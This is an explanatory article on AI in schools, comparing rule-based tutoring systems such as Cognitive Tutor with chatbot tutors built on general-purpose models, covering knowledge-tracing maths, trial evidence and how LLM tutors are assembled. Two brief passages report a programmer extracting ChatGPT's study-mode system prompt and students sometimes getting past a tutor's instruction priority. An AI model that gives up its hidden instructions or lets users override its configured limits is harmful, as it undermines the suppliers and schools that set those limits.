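# General-purpose AI models and task-specific systems in education: safety and oversight

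## Two kinds of AI system used in education

Artificial intelligence in education includes software that tutors students, marks their work, helps their teachers plan or predicts how students will perform. From the 1980s until about 2022, nearly all of it consisted of task-specific systems, which are programs that a team builds and tests for one job, such as teaching algebra, scoring essays or flagging students likely to drop out. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, many students and teachers have started using general-purpose models, which researchers also call foundation models. Developers train these models on broad collections of text, and often images and sound, and each model can do many tasks that nobody built it for separately.

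Suppose a student is stuck on the equation 3x + 5 = 20. She added 5 to the right-hand side instead of subtracting it, so her next line is 3x = 25 rather than 3x = 15.

Suppose she is using an intelligent tutoring system for algebra, a task-specific program that compares a student's steps with a model of the subject and adapts its hints and problems to her. She can enter the next line of algebra or press a hint button, but she can do little else. When she enters 3x = 25, the software compares it with the lines its rules can produce from the original equation. Some rules are correct algebra, and others reproduce common mistakes, one of which gives 3x = 25. The program then displays the message an author wrote for that mistake, perhaps a reminder that subtracting 5 undoes adding 5, with the numbers from this problem filled in. It also lowers its running estimate of her skill at such steps (its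 learner model) and may set her another problem of the same sort. If she makes a mistake that no author foresaw, the program can mark the line wrong but cannot explain why.

The same student could open a chatbot instead. She can type "i dont get it", paste in the whole worksheet, photograph her crossed-out working or ask in Spanish. She may get x = 5 with full working, a question in return, or an explanation that fits her mistake better than any stock message could. The model generates its reply a word or part of a word at a time, picking each from probabilities it learned in training, so she may get a different reply if she asks again tomorrow. She can also use the same chatbot for help with her history essay or a quarrel at home.

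The most important difference for safety is whether a person wrote the system's replies. A publisher can print every message template in the algebra tutor and have a mathematics teacher read them all. The chatbot generates its replies during the conversation, so nobody reads them before the student does. Reviewers can test samples, and developers can make some replies more likely than others, but they cannot check every reply in advance.

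A task-specific system does not have to be written by hand. A computer may derive a dropout predictor's formula from thousands of student records, but the predictor is still task-specific because it produces one number for one question, and a school can later compare that number with what happened. An essay scorer accepts any essay but returns only a mark. The range of inputs, the range of outputs and the authorship of the outputs can therefore vary separately, so the distinction between the two kinds of system is a matter of degree.

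### Forms in between

Many of the products that companies now sell as AI tutors lie somewhere between the algebra tutor and the chatbot. The cheapest to make is an unmodified general-purpose model to which the supplier adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the student's first message. These might tell it to act as a patient mathematics tutor, ask what the student has tried and withhold the answer. Khanmigo, which the non-profit Khan Academy launched in 2023 on OpenAI's GPT-4, began this way, as did the study mode that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in 2025. The student can still type anything, and the model still generates each reply in response.

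A developer can also train the model further for teaching, using examples and ratings of good tutoring, so that it doesn't rely on instructions alone to ask students questions before giving them answers. The best-known case is Google's LearnLM, a version of its Gemini models introduced in 2024.

A more conservative design places the model inside an older tutoring system. With 3x = 25, the algebra rules would still mark the line wrong and identify the mistake, and the model would only word the hint or answer a follow-up question. Mishra (2026), in *Large Language Models and Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, proposes a similar division of labour. He argues that tutoring systems are precise and consistent, whereas language models produce false information and give varying replies to identical prompts, so the tutoring system should handle structured knowledge and the model should handle open-ended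 exploration. The proposal makes sense as engineering, but it overstates the problem of variation. Human tutors also phrase things differently from one day to the next, which does no harm if the algebra is right each time. Students have also not kept to the proposed division, because they take their ordinary homework to chatbots.

Product labels are a poor guide to these differences. In *When AI Does the Homework, Students Lose the Skills That Matter Most*, a commentary for the research organisation RAND, Schwartz (2026) argues that purpose-built tools show some promise while general-purpose chatbots are hurting learning now. Her example of a purpose-built tool is an AI tutor that does not give students the answers. This classifies products by how they behave with students, which is reasonable, but a tutor made from a general-purpose model and a page of instructions would also count as purpose-built,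 even if the chatbot uses the same model. Its responses to unusual questions would be much harder to predict than the algebra tutor's.

American schools have long used task-specific products such as MATHia from Carnegie Learning, ALEKS from McGraw Hill and the free homework platform ASSISTments. The main general-purpose chatbots are ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude. Besides Khanmigo, school products built on general-purpose models include MagicSchool, which mostly helps teachers plan, and SchoolAI, which lets teachers set up chat spaces for their classes and monitor them.

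### The dispute of 2021

The debate over whether general-purpose models belong in education began before ChatGPT. In August 2021, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford published *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, the report that introduced the term "foundation models". In its education chapter, Ali Malik and colleagues argued that teaching everyone affordably requires methods that can spread quickly across subjects and settings, and that foundation models are unusually well suited to this. A task-specific system like the algebra tutor needs new rules, hints and data about student errors for each new subject, and such data are scarce. On this view, a model that already has broad knowledge could be adapted to each job at much lower cost.

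Blodgett and Madaio replied the same year in *Risks of AI Foundation Models in Education*. They doubted that the benefits would arrive, but their main objections apply "even if foundation models work as described".

Their first concern was homogenisation. When many products use the same model, its developers' choices about data affect all of them. Malik and colleagues had suggested training feedback models on StackOverflow, a question-and-answer forum for programmers. Blodgett and Madaio pointed out that feedback there is often poor teaching and that the forum's culture drives away novices and women. They also cited research on a large web collection used to train language models, whose filter had disproportionately removed documents in dialects associated with minority groups, including African American English. A student who writes in such a dialect may have to change her English to get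 favourable feedback from a model trained on little of it.

They also objected that communities debate in public what schools should teach and how, but training a large model takes so much money and computing power that teachers and students are likely to be involved only after the important choices have been made. They distrusted the promise of scale too, citing the massive open online courses of the 2010s. Advocates had promoted these courses for people who could not afford a university, but most of those who completed them were already well educated and lived in the Global North.

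Some of these criticisms apply to current models better than others. Online courses are an imperfect parallel because they were mostly fixed lectures in English, whereas a model can answer an individual student in her own language, but it is still fair to ask who benefits from either. Teachers can now write a system prompt in plain words, which gives them more say than most ever had over the rules of an algebra tutor, though they still have no say over training. Blodgett and Madaio also complained that the Stanford chapter used "understanding" for three things: a student's grasp of a subject, a model's handling of that subject and a model's handling of students. They denied that models understand anything. Whether or not they were right, current models solve school algebra reliably, and the distinction remains useful. A model can solve 3x + 5 = 20 without working out why a student wrote 25,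 and a teacher who sees the correct solution may assume it can do both.

The two sides disagree about whether having models that can be easily adapted to every subject justifies depending on a few that schools did not shape. In 2021 neither side could cite trials of such models in ordinary classrooms, because hardly any classrooms used them.

### What students and schools use now

Estimates of how many students use AI depend a good deal on whom researchers asked and when. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of about 50 to 84 per cent of American middle and high school students, based on surveys conducted in 2025. The Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 teenagers in September and October 2025 and found that 54 per cent used AI for help with schoolwork, which is near the bottom of that range (Angelo, *More than half of teens are using AI for schoolwork*, 2026). Pew's earlier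 figures were 13 per cent in 2023 and 26 per cent in 2024, but the 2024 survey asked specifically about ChatGPT, according to The Star's *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026). Part of the latest increase may come from the wider question.

RAND's repeated surveys give firmer evidence of growth. Schwartz and Diliberti's *More Students Use AI for Homework* (2026) compared May with December 2025. Over those seven months, the trade publication K-12 Dive reported, use for homework rose from 30 to 46 per cent among middle school students and from 49 to 63 per cent among high school students. Common Sense Media's *Teens Who Use AI for Schoolwork Are Handing Off Critical Thinking* (2026) gave a higher national figure of 70 per cent. The research organisation NORC surveyed 1,017 teenagers aged 13 to 17 for it in April and May 2026, according to Education Week (2026).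 In October, Chatterjee's *Most tweens and teens use AI for schoolwork and emotional support* (2026) reported new survey data showing that four in five teenagers used chatbots, but that figure covers schoolwork and emotional support together. Use in the United States is not especially high by international standards, at least in higher education. Constantin's *Only 6% of teachers say their school’s AI policy is clear* (2026) cited AI Index figures for university students' use in 2025 of 95 per cent in Indonesia, 89 per cent in Australia, and 67 per cent in both the United Kingdom and the United States.

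The fullest picture on the schools' side comes from *AI Diffusion Gaps* (Campos and Singleton, 2026), a survey of 1,254 American school principals conducted between December 2025 and February 2026. Ninety per cent said that teachers at their school were using generative AI by June 2025, up from 6 per cent three years earlier. Yet 76 per cent of schools had no licence or contract for AI tutoring. About 90 per cent of teachers and principals used ChatGPT and around half used Gemini, while MagicSchool and SchoolAI were each used by less than 10 per cent. School staff therefore typically use a general chatbot directly, with no educational supplier in between. This bears out one half of the worry about homogenisation, that use is concentrated on a few models. A survey of principals cannot settle whether teaching and learning have become more alike as a result.

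Schools have been slower to set rules. Campos and Singleton found that 58 per cent of schools had no written policy on generative AI. Stanford HAI reports that about half of middle and high schools have some policy, with 28 per cent permitting use in some circumstances and 22 per cent not permitting it. Only 6 per cent of teachers say the policies are clear, and 47 per cent of students have wanted to use AI for schoolwork without knowing whether they were allowed to.

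A task-specific system such as an algebra tutor usually reaches students because their school chose it, whereas a general-purpose chatbot is already on their phones, and a school that never adopted it has no record of its responses. Many students also get around school blocks on AI tools. Common Sense Media found that 44 per cent of teenagers who use AI for schoolwork had met a block on a school network or device, and 59 per cent of those had switched to a personal device, or about a quarter of all teenagers who use AI for schoolwork.

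### Safety, and how researchers measure learning

In education, "safety" can mean three different protections, and a product can offer one without the others. The most familiar is protection from harmful content, such as sexual material, encouragement to self-harm or bad advice in a crisis. An algebra tutor with prewritten hints is very unlikely to produce such content, but a chatbot can, because students may raise any subject with it. The Pew Research Center (2026) found that 12 per cent of American teenagers had used chatbots for emotional support or advice.

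Safety can also mean protecting learning and making fair decisions about students, neither of which a filter for violent content does. A student who copies the answer x = 5 from an AI system has not practised any algebra. Researchers call this cognitive offloading, which means letting a tool do the thinking that the exercise was meant to make the student do. Fairness matters when a school relies on software to grade an essay, predict who will drop out or decide who has cheated. The result should not depend on a student's dialect, race or disability.

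A reviewer can often spot harmful content by reading a transcript. Damage to learning is harder to see, since a pleasant and accurate conversation may leave the student no better at algebra. Comparing students who use a tutor with those who don't can also mislead, because students who choose to use one may already be more motivated. Researchers therefore prefer randomised trials, which randomly assign students, classes or schools to use a tool or go without it. If test scores later differ by more than chance would produce, researchers can attribute the difference to the tool. They report it in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread around the average. On a test with an SD of 100 points, an effect of 0.1 SD is a gain of 10 points, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 54th.

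Strong studies of any kind are still scarce. According to K-12 Dive, in March 2026 Stanford's SCALE Initiative reviewed more than 1,100 research papers on AI in schools and found 20 that evaluated a tool's effect on students or teachers.

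## How task-specific tutoring systems work and fail

Researchers have built and tested intelligent tutoring systems for about forty years, so there is far more evidence about them than about chatbots. They are also easier to explain, because people wrote most of their rules. *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Kulik and Fletcher, 2016) traces the standard description of these systems to the 1980s. In that description, a system has a model of the subject, a model of the student and a set of rules for choosing what to present next. John Anderson and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University added a fourth part, an interface in which students can show their working as well as their answer.

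### From a student's step to a hint

Anderson's group also developed Cognitive Tutor, the predecessor of MATHia and the most widely used of these systems. *Cognitive Tutor Algebra I* (Corbett, 2002) describes an algebra problem that the tutor sets. A hot-air balloon at 350 feet is rising by 90 feet a minute, while a blimp at 8,500 feet begins to descend by 250 feet a minute. The student must work out, among other things, when they will be at the same height. She labels a worksheet with a column for time and one for each aircraft, enters 90X + 350 and 8500 − 250X as the formulas for their heights, and solves the resulting equation in a separate window. She also graphs both lines. Because each worksheet cell has one purpose, the program can check a number in the blimp's column against the blimp's height without interpreting any English.

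The subject model consists of if-then rules. For example, if an equation has the form X + a = b, then subtract a from both sides. The tutor compares each of the student's steps with those the rules can produce, which Corbett calls model tracing. A wrong step turns red, with a short message if the tutor's developers anticipated the mistake. The student can also ask for help at any step, usually available in three levels: a goal, general advice on reaching it, and concrete instructions. For 3x + 5 = 20, the hints might run from "get the x term on its own" to "subtract 5 from both sides".

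The computer scientist Kurt VanLehn calls what a tutoring system does within a single problem the inner loop, and the choice of the next problem the outer loop. By his definition, older computer-assisted instruction had only the outer loop. It marked the finished answer and moved on, which is of little use to a student stuck on the second line of a solution.

### Estimating what a student knows

Cognitive Tutor keeps a separate estimate of the student's knowledge of each rule they are supposed to learn. It uses these estimates to choose the next problem and displays them as a row of bars. Corbett and Anderson published the method for calculating them, Bayesian knowledge tracing, in the mid-1990s. According to *KT Learning Lab 1*, a set of teaching notes, it is still the most widely used method of its kind at scale.

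The method assumes that a student either knows a skill or does not, and it tracks the probability that she does. As van de Sande (2013), in *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing Model*, sets out, each skill has four parameters:

- the prior, L₀, is the probability that the student knows the skill before her first question;
- the slip rate, S, is the probability that she answers wrongly although she knows it;
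- the guess rate, G, is the probability that she answers correctly although she does not know it;
- the learning rate, T, is the probability that she learns it at any one question, if she did not know it already.

After each answer, the program updates the current estimate, L, in two stages. It first applies Bayes' rule to the answer to get an intermediate value, K.

After a right answer: K = L(1 − S) / [L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G]

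After a wrong answer: K = LS / [LS + (1 − L)(1 − G)]

It then allows for the chance that the student has learned the skill by working on the question.

New L = K + (1 − K)T

Suppose the skill is undoing an addition, as in 3x + 5 = 20, with a prior of 0.30, a slip rate of 0.10, a guess rate of 0.20 and a learning rate of 0.15. Out of 100 students, 30 know the skill, and 27 of those answer the first question correctly. Of the 70 who do not know it, 14 guess correctly. So 27 of the 41 correct answers come from students who know the skill, and K is 27/41, or 0.66. A student who answered correctly therefore has a 0.34 chance of not knowing the skill, and in that case a 15 per cent chance of learning it from the question, which raises the estimate to 0.66 + 0.34 × 0.15, or 0.71.

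| Answers so far | K, after weighing the last answer | L, after allowing for learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.30 |
| Right | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Right, right | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Right, right, right | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Right, wrong | 0.23 | 0.35 |

Cognitive Tutor typically treats a skill as mastered when the estimated probability that the student knows it reaches 0.95, so a student who gets the first three questions right can move on. If the student gets the second question wrong, the estimate drops to 0.35 and the student needs three more right answers (0.75, 0.94, 0.99), for a total of five questions.

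Corbett reports an experiment on whether this extra practice is worthwhile. Ten students worked through 30 problems in a programming tutor, and twelve others did the same 30 plus as many more as the estimates indicated they needed. The second group did 42 problems on average and took only 15 per cent longer. On a later test they averaged 85 per cent, against 68 per cent for the first group. The result is encouraging but not conclusive, because the experiment was small and the tutor's own developers ran it.

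### What an overseer can check

The whole calculation fits on a page, so a school or regulator with access to the system can check it in detail. A reviewer can read every prewritten hint, inspect the four parameters for each skill, and reject any values that make no sense. Van de Sande shows that if the guess and slip rates add up to more than 1, right answers lower the estimate and wrong answers raise it, and that if the learning rate is above 1 − S/(1 − G), the estimate rises even after a wrong answer. In the example, the limit on the learning rate is 0.875, well above 0.15.

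A reviewer can also replay a decision. Suppose a parent asks why their daughter had to solve another equation on Tuesday. In the log, her previous answers are right, wrong and right, which gives 0.75. The program set another problem because that is below the 0.95 threshold. Anyone who enters the same answers and parameters into the formulas will get the same number, even a year later.

Most usefully, the estimates predict one thing, so there is one error rate to measure. A school can give a paper test to the students the program has passed and count how many fail. Corbett did something similar with 25 students who used the programming tutor. The estimates predicted an average test score of 86 per cent, and the students averaged 81 per cent. The correlation between predicted and actual scores was 0.66, which is good enough for choosing practice problems but would be a poor basis for a final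 grade.

Some task-specific tutors are harder to inspect. Deep knowledge tracing replaces the four parameters with a neural network, whose many weights have no separate meaning that a teacher could check. Its predictions can still be good. Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Problems with Large Language Models for Learner Modelling* that it predicted students' next answers better than a language model did. A school can measure its error rate in the same way, but would largely have to trust the reasons for a particular decision.

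### When the estimate is wrong

Readable parameters may still be wrong. Developers estimate them from past students' answers, and van de Sande shows that a common method leaves them ambiguous. If developers fit the model to class averages, a high guess rate with a low prior can produce exactly the same curve as a low guess rate with a higher prior.

If the guess rate in the example is changed from 0.20 to 0.40 and the prior from 0.30 to 0.02, the model still predicts that 41 per cent of students will get the first question right and 48 per cent the second, and its predictions for every later question are also unchanged. But three right answers in a row now raise the estimate to only 0.69 instead of 0.99, so the student has to keep practising when the original version would have passed her. A graph of class averages cannot show which version is correct. Fitting the model to each student's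 own sequence of answers removes the ambiguity.

Because the learning rate allows some chance that the student learns from every question, the estimate never falls to zero. With the example's parameters, the estimate for a student who gets everything wrong settles at about 0.17. If it had started at 0.05, her first wrong answer would raise it to 0.16. This hardly matters when the threshold is 0.95, but a teacher who saw the estimate rise after a mistake could reasonably wonder what it measured.

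A harder problem is that students can get answers right for the wrong reason. Corbett reports that the programming tutor consistently overestimated test scores by about 10 per cent, and that studies suggested this was because some students were learning shallow rules that worked in the tutor but not on the test. For example, an algebra student might learn to subtract whatever number is next to the x term. That works for 3x + 5 = 20 and every other problem in a section on undoing addition, but it fails for 3x − 5 = 10. None of the four parameters represents learning a shallow rule, so the program would record that the student had mastered the skill.

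### Whether students learned more

Developers of tutoring software took their early target from research on human tutors. In 1984 the psychologist Benjamin Bloom reported that tutored students scored 2 standard deviations (SD) higher than students in ordinary classes. Kulik and Fletcher point out that this figure came from two studies by Bloom's graduate students, in which the tutored students also had special mastery-learning materials. Those materials alone raised scores by 1.2 SD, and the tutors added 0.8 SD. Across five reviews of human tutoring, the median gain was 0.40 SD.

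In *Now that ITS are as effective as human tutors*, VanLehn (2011) tested the common belief that tutoring works better the more finely the tutor responds to a student's work. His review found gains of 0.79 SD for human tutors and 0.76 SD for software that responds to each step. Software that responded in still finer detail did no better, so he proposed that the benefit plateaus. The software came close to human tutors as much because the humans' results were modest as because the software worked well.

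Kulik and Fletcher gathered 50 controlled evaluations that compared intelligent tutoring systems with conventional teaching. The median gain was 0.66 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th to the 75th percentile. The largest gain, 3.18 standard deviations, came from a tutor for US Navy technicians. Its students outscored those in a classroom course more than twice as long, but only 24 people took part in the evaluation.

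The size of the gain depended heavily on the test. It averaged 0.73 SD in the 38 evaluations that used tests written locally for the study, but 0.13 SD in the nine that used standardised tests. Kulik and Fletcher had excluded studies whose tests reused items from the lessons, which reduces the risk that developers wrote tests to suit their own products. They argue that the local tests measured the multi-step problem solving that the tutors taught, whereas the standardised tests were mostly multiple-choice. This is plausible, and one early study of the algebra tutor found a similar difference in the same students, with gains of 0.99 SD on problem-solving tests and 0.36 SD on standardised ones. Still, a school whose students will sit a state examination has more reason to expect a gain of 0.13 SD than 0.73 SD. The studies that used standardised tests also tended to be large and set in ordinary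 schools, where gains would probably be smaller on any test.

In the largest trial of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I, John Pane and colleagues at RAND randomly assigned 73 high schools and 74 middle schools in seven states either to adopt the tutor and its textbook or to keep their existing algebra course. The US Department of Education provided about $6 million. About 25,500 students took part over two years, with a new group of students in the second year. The trial found no significant effect in the first year. In the second, high school students with the tutor scored about 0.2 SD higher, equivalent to moving from the 50th to the 58th percentile, according to the Institute of Education Sciences' *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra One Implemented at Scale*. The estimate for middle schools was similar but not statistically significant.

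Du Boulay (2016) called this limited evidence and noted that the researchers had not strongly controlled how classrooms used the tutor. The researchers had limited their control on purpose, to find out what happens when schools get only the support that any customer would get. This makes the result a better guide for a school than one from a closely supervised experiment.

It is less clear why the second year went better. *Mastery Learning in Practice* (Israni, Sales and Pane, 2018) examined the software's logs for 4,460 high school students in the trial. The median student used the software for 33 hours in the first year and 24 in the second. Teachers can move students to a new section even if the program estimates that they haven't mastered the current one, and they did this much more often in the second year. If the tutor worked by making students wait for mastery, the effect should have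 been smaller that year, but it was larger. Yet when the study compared students within the data, moving on early appeared to lower their scores. Perhaps teachers got better at running the course. An older study described by Kulik and Fletcher is consistent with this. Classes gained 0.96 SD under a teacher who had experience with the software, and lost 0.23 SD under two teachers who were new to it and marked papers while their students worked at the screen.

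### Failures in the classroom

A student can also get through a tutor's problems without doing the algebra. She can click for hints until the last one gives her the answer, or enter one number after another until one is correct. Researchers call this gaming the system, and students did it long before they had chatbots. *Why Students Engage in Gaming the System Behavior in Interactive Learning Environments* puts the share of students who do it at least some of the time at 10 to 40 per cent, depending on the system.

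In *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom* (2004), Baker, Corbett and colleagues found that gaming the tutor was more strongly associated with poor learning than any other off-task behaviour. The frequency of gaming was as closely related to students' final test scores as their prior knowledge was. This does not prove that gaming caused the low scores. *Effect of Gamification on Gamers* links gaming more to frustration than to general disengagement, so some of these students may have gamed the tutor because the problems were too hard.

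Gaming rarely raises the learner model's estimate of a student's skill directly, because most versions count only the first attempt at a step and treat a request for help as an error. The student gets past the current problem, but her estimate stays low, so the program sets her another of the same kind, which she may also game. According to the Global Learning Council's *Gaming the System*, Baker found that automatically returning students to the material they had gamed through halved the behaviour.

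The software helps much less when a student's difficulty is one its model doesn't cover. Suppose a student solving 3x + 5 = 20 reads 3x as a two-digit number beginning with 3. She looks for a number in the thirties that makes 20 when she adds 5, and there isn't one. Unless an author anticipated this misreading, the software marks her attempts wrong without explaining why. The last hints tell her to subtract 5 and then divide by 3, and she can follow both instructions without learning what 3x means. A student who reads English poorly, or who has not slept because of trouble at home, produces the same record of errors. In each case the software lowers its estimate of the student's skill and assigns more equations, until the section runs out of problems or a teacher moves her on. The software doesn't give her a false explanation, but somebody else has to find out what is wrong.

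Students may not see a tutor's message even when it is the right one. Corbett cites eye-tracking studies of the algebra tutor in which students often did not read the error messages or even notice them. Other students did not want to use such software, and The Hechinger Report concludes that low engagement was the main weakness of the older tutors. Corbett quotes a teacher whose students had come to love the class, but letters to a developer are weak evidence.

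Developers could cover more misconceptions and more subjects, but this took a lot of work. Corbett estimated that each hour of classroom activity required just over 100 hours of work, including the textbook, programming, teacher training and evaluation. At that rate, a 150-hour course would take one person more than eight years. Corbett still considered the cost competitive, and thought new courses might be limited more by a shortage of people trained to analyse how students think about a subject and turn that into rules. Mishra names cost as one of two main reasons why tutoring systems never became common in classrooms. The other is that schools judge students by broad measures such as grades and attendance, so they have little use for a separate estimate of every skill. Cognitive Tutor was a success by the standards of the field, with more than 125,000 students in its algebra and geometry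 courses in 2001–02.

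## How a general-purpose model is turned into a tutor

An intelligent tutoring system takes years to write, but a supplier can now make a conversational tutor by writing a page of instructions for a model that another company has trained. Other things also shape the tutor's replies, and the model's developer, the supplier and the school each control different parts of the process.

Suppose the student who wrote 3x = 25 takes a photo of her working and sends it to such a tutor with the message "i dont get it".

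### What shapes the reply

A tutor starts as a base model, which a developer such as OpenAI or Google has trained to predict the next word or part of a word in a very large body of text. The model learns English and algebra from this training. A base model only continues text, so it might follow "i dont get it" with more complaints like those on a homework forum. The developer alone decides what goes into the training data. Hooshyar and colleagues list several ways prejudice can enter at this stage, including the choice of web pages, the judgements people make when they clean the text, and the training itself, which can strengthen stereotypes already in the data. Customising the model for schools later does not necessarily remove these prejudices.

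The developer then trains the model to act as an assistant. People write sample replies for it to imitate, and raters compare replies to the same message and mark the one they prefer. A second model learns to predict the raters' choices, and the developer adjusts the first model until its replies score well on those predictions. Engineers call this use of raters' preferences reinforcement learning from human feedback. The developer writes guidelines for the raters, but their own tastes can also carry over into the model. Raters usually judge a reply without finding out whether a student who read it could solve the next equation alone.

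Helping a student learn can conflict with giving her what she asks for. An office worker who asks an assistant for a spreadsheet formula should get the formula, not a question. A student who asks for the value of x wants to finish her worksheet, but if the assistant finishes it for her, she loses the practice it was meant to provide. A tutor must therefore sometimes withhold the answer. However, a student who is still stuck after three hints may learn more from a worked solution, and even the algebra tutor's last hint reveals the step.

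*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research on tutors built from large language models (LLMs), describes an experiment that measured this conflict by training a tutor on simulated students. Rewarding the tutor when students solved the problem immediately led it to give away more solutions, while with stricter teaching fewer students finished in the short term.

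Some developers add training for teaching. *LearnLM* (2024) describes how Google's LearnLM team trained a model to follow teaching instructions. The team chose not to define good teaching, because what suits one age group, subject or culture may be wrong for another. Each sample conversation began with its own instruction, such as not to reveal the answer, and raters judged replies by how closely they followed it. Vague instructions backfired because the model learned to ignore them. Training on the ratings worked much better than training on sample conversations alone.

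Google mixed this material into Gemini's general training so that the model would keep its other abilities. The precaution was sensible, since Adak and colleagues cite a study in which training on tutoring dialogues made models less truthful and worse at reasoning. To test LearnLM, experienced tutors played students in 49 scenarios and other experts compared the transcripts. The experts' average preference for LearnLM was 13 per cent over the Gemini model it came from and 31 per cent over OpenAI's GPT-4o, both of which have since been superseded. No actual students took part, and *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?* (2026) adds that such ratings do not directly test whether a model can keep to a curriculum or estimate what a student knows.

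The product's supplier writes the system prompt, and model developers train their models to give it priority over anything the student types. This lets a tutor withhold an answer even when the student demands it. An earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, ranked OpenAI's own rules first, then the instructions of the company building the product, then the user's. Models learn this order only as a tendency, so a persistent student can sometimes get around it.

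OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* explains that the company built ChatGPT's study mode with a system prompt so that it could change the instructions quickly in response to feedback. It accepted that this would cause "some inconsistent behavior and mistakes across conversations", and planned to train the behaviour into its main models later. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) got ChatGPT to print what he thinks is the real prompt, so a teacher can read it. She would learn much less from it than from the algebra tutor's hints, because the prompt only describes the kind of reply the model should give. Study mode was optional at its launch in 2025, and BGR reported that parents could not lock a student into it.

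Next, the product may search a store of course material for passages that match the student's message and add them to the model's input, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. A teacher can influence the reply by uploading the textbook chapter and her own notes. If the chapter teaches students to solve equations by doing the same thing to both sides, the reply is more likely to explain it that way. The search can return the wrong passage, particularly when a message such as "i dont get it" contains very little to match. Even when the search returns the right passage, the model may not follow it.

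Many products also use content filters, which are separate programs that score the student's message and the model's draft reply for things like sexual content or self-harm. The developer, the supplier or both may run them. A strict filter can block a biology question, while a loose one lets harmful text through. These filters do not check algebra, so a friendly reply that wrongly confirms 3x = 25 would pass.

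The student might then read: "You added 5 to the right-hand side. What would you get if you added 5 to the left-hand side as well?" This is a good question because the answer, 3x + 10, shows her that adding 5 does not get rid of the 5. But if a parent asks why the tutor chose it, the school cannot trace the decision as it could with the algebra tutor's estimates. To repeat the conversation, the school would need the same version of the model, which the developer may have updated, and the same system prompt, retrieved passages and settings for random variation. Even an exact repetition would not explain the choice in a way a teacher could check.

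### Photographs, speech and memory

A multimodal model converts a photograph into the same kind of numbers it uses for words, so it can respond to the student's working and her message together. She doesn't have to type any algebra, and the model can locate the line where she went wrong. But unlike Cognitive Tutor's worksheet, a photograph has no labelled cells to show what each number stands for. If the model misses a minus sign or treats a crossed-out line as current, it may give correct help for the wrong problem. A supplier can reduce this risk by showing her the equation as the model read it and asking her to confirm it before the model helps.

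Speech helps students who read or type with difficulty, but spoken algebra is ambiguous. "Three times x plus five" could mean 3x + 5 or 3(x + 5), and "fifteen" sounds much like "fifty". Some products transcribe the student's speech before the model processes it, so a mistake in the transcript affects everything that follows. A student who only hears the reply may not realise that the tutor misheard her.

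Products can also store notes from earlier conversations and add them to later ones. According to California State University, Northridge (CSUN), study mode adapts its replies to a student's past chats if she has memory switched on. A note might record that she tends to add when she should subtract. That note can remain after she has stopped making the mistake, whereas Bayesian knowledge tracing updates its estimate with each new answer. If her brother borrows the account, his mistakes may end up in her notes. Models can also drift from the difficulty level set for a student as a conversation goes on, as happened in a study of Spanish tutors cited by Adak and colleagues.

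### Whether language models can track what a student knows

A tutor needs some idea of what a student knows in order to choose between a hint and a full solution. A language model does not keep a separate estimate for each skill unless someone adds one. Researchers can still test it the way they test learner models, by asking it to predict whether a student will get the next question right.

In December 2025, Hooshyar and colleagues published a comparison of this kind using ASSISTments records for 2009–10. After cleaning, the data contained about 450,000 answers from 7,981 students, of whom 724 made up the test group. They compared deep knowledge tracing, the neural-network learner model, with Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta. They tested Llama both as released and after fine-tuning (further training) on other students' records.

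Their main measure was AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. They also compared successive estimates of the same skill, counting an update as wrong if the estimate fell after a right answer or rose after a wrong one.

| Model | AUC | Accuracy | Updates in the wrong direction | Average size of update |
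|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep knowledge tracing | 0.83 | 75% | 41% | 0.11 |
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 0.77 | 72% | 45% | 0.29 |
| Llama 3 8B, as released | 0.69 | 64% | 50% | 0.12 |

Always predicting a right answer would have been 59 per cent accurate. Llama as released did only slightly better, and it identified just a fifth of the wrong answers. Fine-tuning made it nearly as accurate as deep knowledge tracing but left its estimates unstable. When one student correctly answered three questions in a row on multiplying and dividing integers, the fine-tuned model's estimate for that skill rose, dropped to 50 per cent and then rose to 85 per cent. A tutor that relied on it could have sent the student back to easier work straight after a right answer. Fine-tuning also took 198 hours on two powerful processors, while deep knowledge tracing trained in under a minute on a modest one.

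Hooshyar and colleagues conclude that language models alone are unsuitable for tracking students' knowledge, but their results support a narrower conclusion. They describe deep knowledge tracing's updates as "directionally correct", yet 41 per cent went the wrong way. The language model they tested, Llama 3 8B, was small and already dated. Its input identified each question only by a number, such as "Quiz 3950", and the name of a skill, so anything it had learned about algebra was of little use for predicting how a student would do.

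The wording of the questions does seem to matter. A month earlier, Norris, Gal and Bulathwela (2025) had fine-tuned a still smaller Llama model on the full text of mathematics questions from the learning platform Eedi in *Next Token Knowledge Tracing*. The model reached an AUC of 0.90, against 0.73 for deep knowledge tracing on the same data. When they replaced the text with question numbers, its AUC fell to 0.77.

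Text helps much less when the model has not been fine-tuned. In *FoundationalASSIST*, Worden, Heffernan and colleagues (2026) gave four larger open models the full questions and the students' actual answers. Predicting that every answer would be right was 51.3 per cent accurate, and the best model was only about five percentage points more accurate than that. Llama 3.3 70B correctly predicted 85 per cent of right answers but only 13 per cent of wrong ones, so a tutor that relied on it would miss most struggling students.

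Bhattacharyya, Mitton and colleagues (2026), in *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate*, found a similar gap with data from 1,600 students. Specialised models were 72 to 73 per cent accurate. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and a Qwen model scored between 59 and 66.5 per cent, no better than a baseline that used only each question's average difficulty. A very small Llama model reached 71 per cent after fine-tuning. The researchers estimated that serving 100,000 students for a year would cost under $2 with the specialised models and at least $1,230 with the language models. Most of the researchers work for Eedi, which has an interest in specialised models, but their accuracy results agree with those of Worden's group.

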